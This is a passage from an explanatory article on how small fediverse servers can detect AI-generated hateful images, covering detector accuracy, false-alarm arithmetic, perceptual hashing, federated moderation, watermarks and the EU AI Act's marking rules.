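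The other method was to retrain Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model small enough for one good graphics card, on 698 hateful and 640 harmless pictures. It caught 97.2% of the hateful pictures. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the hateful pictures and raises few false alarms. The retrained model scored 0.979, the rewriting method 0.962, and GPT-5.5, the best unmodified detector, 0.864.

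Some evidence suggests that these gains would carry over to new material. The researchers tested both methods on scenes the retrained model had not seen in training. They also kept the toy character Labubu out of its training, and it still caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu pictures.

But a new character is the easiest kind of novelty to handle, because the stereotype stays the same. All the hateful images came from only 65 source scenes, and most of the stereotypes came from English-language sites. The rewriting method also depends on a person's presence to make the insult obvious. In the clip about groceries "promised" 3,000 years ago, the thief is already a Jewish man, so there is nothing to rewrite. In the pizza-shop clip, the insult is the number six million. A detector without examples of either joke would probably let both through.

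Moderators could explain a new joke to the detector. Chu and colleagues tried something similar by giving the general models a fuller description of the forms hate can take. Gemini's catch rate rose from 66.9% to 81.4%, but GPT-5.5's rose only from 76.1% to 79.3%. Someone also has to notice the joke first, and by then people may have posted it on the server several times.

### Why most alarms would be false

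Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hateful pictures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server receives 10,000 images a day and 20 of them are hateful. A detector catches 74% of hateful images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It finds about 15 of the 20, and it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless images. The share of alarms that are right is

correct share = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

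where *r* is the share of hateful images caught (0.74), *f* the false-alarm rate (0.01) and *b* the share of all images that are hateful (0.002). The answer is 13%.

If the software deleted everything it flagged, it would wrongly remove 100 pictures a day. It is much more useful for choosing which pictures a person checks. At ten seconds each, checking the 115 flagged pictures takes about 19 minutes, while checking all 10,000 would take nearly 28 hours.

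The same calculation changes the ranking of the two fixes. Judging by its published scores, the retrained model raised roughly 50 false alarms among the 3,650 harmless test pictures, or about 1.3%, compared with 0.08% for the rewriting method.

| Detector on the invented server | Hateful images found, of 20 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 15 | 100 | 13% |
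| Rewriting method | 19 | 8 | 69% |
| Retrained model | 19 | 130 | 13% |

The retrained model has the better F1 only because about half the test pictures were hateful, so false alarms had little effect on the score. On a real server, where a much smaller share of pictures would be hateful, false alarms would matter most.

There would probably be more than eight false alarms a day, because the harmless test pictures showed everyday or neutral scenes. A real server also hosts museum photographs of Nazi posters, cartoons that mock racists, and drawings of animal characters.

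The rewriting method also needs three requests to an AI model for each picture, or 30,000 a day here. At a tenth of a cent per request, that costs about $900 a month, a lot for a server funded by donations. The study's version would send members' pictures to Google, while the retrained model could run on the server's own equipment.

During a raid, most alarms are correct. If attackers send another 500 hateful pictures in a day, the detector in the first example flags about 385 of the 520. It still raises 100 false alarms, so 79% of its alarms are correct. A moderator could reasonably let the software hide flagged pictures until she has checked them, then switch that setting off when the raid ends.

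### Fingerprints and fresh copies

An ordinary hash matches only exact copies, so moderators use a perceptual hash, which changes only a little when the picture does. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook published in 2019, shrinks a picture to a small grey version, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and records them as a code of 256 ones and zeros. The codes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half of their places. If two codes differ in no more than about 30 places, the software treats the pictures as copies, even if someone has resized one or saved it at lower quality.

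Shared fingerprints work well against a file that many people repost. After a gunman streamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video within a day, 1.2 million of them during upload. It also found more than 800 altered versions, each of which needed its own fingerprint. The song celebrating the deaths of Jews was a similar case, and platforms could have shared an audio fingerprint to detect copies of it.

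With an image generator, people can make new hateful pictures instead of reposting old ones, which makes a shared list of known files less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that servers receive 1,000 hateful pictures in a month, made up of 50 files posted 20 times each. If moderators list each file the first time it appears, the list blocks the other 950 posts. If people instead generate all 1,000 pictures afresh, each from the same short request, the list blocks none. If half are new and the rest are 25 files posted 20 times each, it blocks 475. The clips about the "promised" groceries spread as new versions, with each maker producing their own take on the joke. Looser matching could group pictures that show the same scene, but it would also catch more pictures that merely look alike.

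A match also shows only that the file is on a list. A caricature has the same fingerprint whether a Jewish organisation posts it as documentation or someone posts it as a joke, so a person still has to look at the context.

The best-known shared list belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Members exchange fingerprints of files, not the files. The list covers terrorist and violent extremist material, such as attackers' videos and manifestos, so most hateful cartoons fall outside it. Applicants must publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights standards. Small companies have taken part, including the Polish text-sharing site JustPaste.it, but a volunteer who runs a community of 300 people is unlikely to meet these requirements.

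ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit founded in 2025 with funding from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, doesn't require membership. It publishes free software that a server's operators can install and change, such as Osprey, which Discord built to detect suspicious activity and act on it. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text using a policy the moderator writes. The moderator could add a sentence about the latest hateful joke without retraining the model. However, the model can't process images, and somebody has to install it, pay for a suitable computer and review what it flags. Moderators are already short of time for this work, and IFTAS has closed most of the services that used to help them.

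### Pooling the judgement of fifty servers

Servers could also share what their moderators have learned about new posts. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FedMod, a system that works in rounds, using 219,577 public posts collected from 50 Mastodon servers between March and June 2023.

1. Each server trains a small language model on 16 posts labelled harmful or harmless, and adds another 16 in each later round, up to 128.
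2. It finds the two servers whose trending hashtags are most like its own.
3. The three servers exchange the parameters of their models and average them. The labelled posts stay where they are.

Servers that trained alone scored 0.63 on average at recognising harmful posts, and those that shared scored 0.71. The measure, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless posts. Harmless posts are easy to classify correctly, which raises the score. On average, 7.48% of posts were harmful. If the software makes as many false alarms as misses, a score of 0.71 means that it finds about 46% of the harmful posts and that more than half of its alarms are wrong. A score of 0.63 means it finds about 32%.

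Pooling also reduced the effect of labelling mistakes. When Bin Zia and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate careless moderators, the shared models outperformed the separate ones by 14.54%. When a quarter of the servers had exactly opposite rules, sharing still helped the others, but when half did, sharing made results worse. The researchers acknowledge that this test was artificial but warn that attackers might deliberately join with opposite labels. Since FedMod matches servers by their hashtags, an attacker could try to be matched with a server by copying its hashtags.

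The labels came from Perspective, Google's scoring tool, so the study shows how well servers can jointly learn to predict Perspective's scores, which may not match their moderators' judgments of harm. The system reads only text, and no server has used it in practice. Adapting it to caricatures would require moderators to label examples, and small servers receive few.

### Marks that generators leave behind

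One of the two main forms of provenance label is a signed record stored with the file, usually in the C2PA format, which lists the tool that made the picture and any later edits. Anyone can remove this record, and it may be lost when a platform converts the file. Mastodon removes hidden data from uploaded photos, partly so that members don't reveal where they took them, and this probably deletes the provenance record too.

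The other form is a watermark in the picture itself. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* tested a method in which software divides the picture into 32 segments and adds a faint random pattern to each, either positive or negative, to spell out a code. Someone who knows the pattern can read the code. Watermarks of this type survived blurring well. The proposed code identifies the user who made the picture, which would help trace a harasser but also a dissident who made a cartoon of a president.

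Either form depends on the generator adding the mark, and users of an open-weight model can remove that step. With the programs that came with the first Stable Diffusion, they only had to delete a line of code. A developer can instead train a model so that everything it draws contains the mark, but a user can remove the mark by training the model further. Many casual users would never bother, but committed extremists would. A moderator who sees no mark can't tell whether a person drew the picture, a platform stripped the mark or the maker switched it off.

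A mark could still help a moderator decide where to look. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 images on the invented server carry one, including 15 of the 20 hateful images. Running the 74% detector on only the marked images would find 11 hateful ones and raise 10 false alarms, so about half the alarms would be right instead of 13%. But it would miss all five unmarked hateful images. This method would also stop working against extremists if they stopped using tools that add marks.

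### Who has to add marks

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of systems that generate pictures, video, sound or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Suppliers who break the rule face the same maximum fines as developers of general-purpose models.

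The law doesn't prescribe a method. A voluntary code of practice published in June advises suppliers to combine several, because no single technique is effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems all at once, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

Open-weight models fall largely outside the duty to mark AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish between an AI system, which people can use directly, and a model, which is one of its components. An image app has to mark its pictures even if it is free and open-source, but a developer who publishes only the weights does not have to build marking in, though the Commission encourages it. A company that turns those weights into an app takes on the duty, but when someone runs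 the weights at home, there may be no such company involved. The first draft of the code suggested that developers of open-weight models train a mark into the weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*.

The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to label them visibly, but it exempts those acting in a purely personal capacity, as most casual makers do. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, so the duty could cover foreign operators who post anti-Muslim deepfakes for Facebook payouts, if Europeans see them. Collecting a fine from someone in Pakistan would be difficult, however. Garina adds that under the draft guidelines, clearly fictional scenes such as talking animals are generally not deepfakes, so the squirrel video would need no visible label.

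A Mastodon server that only carries other people's pictures has no duty under Article 50. The Commission "strongly" encourages such services to preserve marks, which would require many servers to change how their software handles uploads.

California now requires generators from developers of any size to add a hidden mark. Neither law can ensure that pictures made with a copy of an older model already on someone's computer carry a mark.
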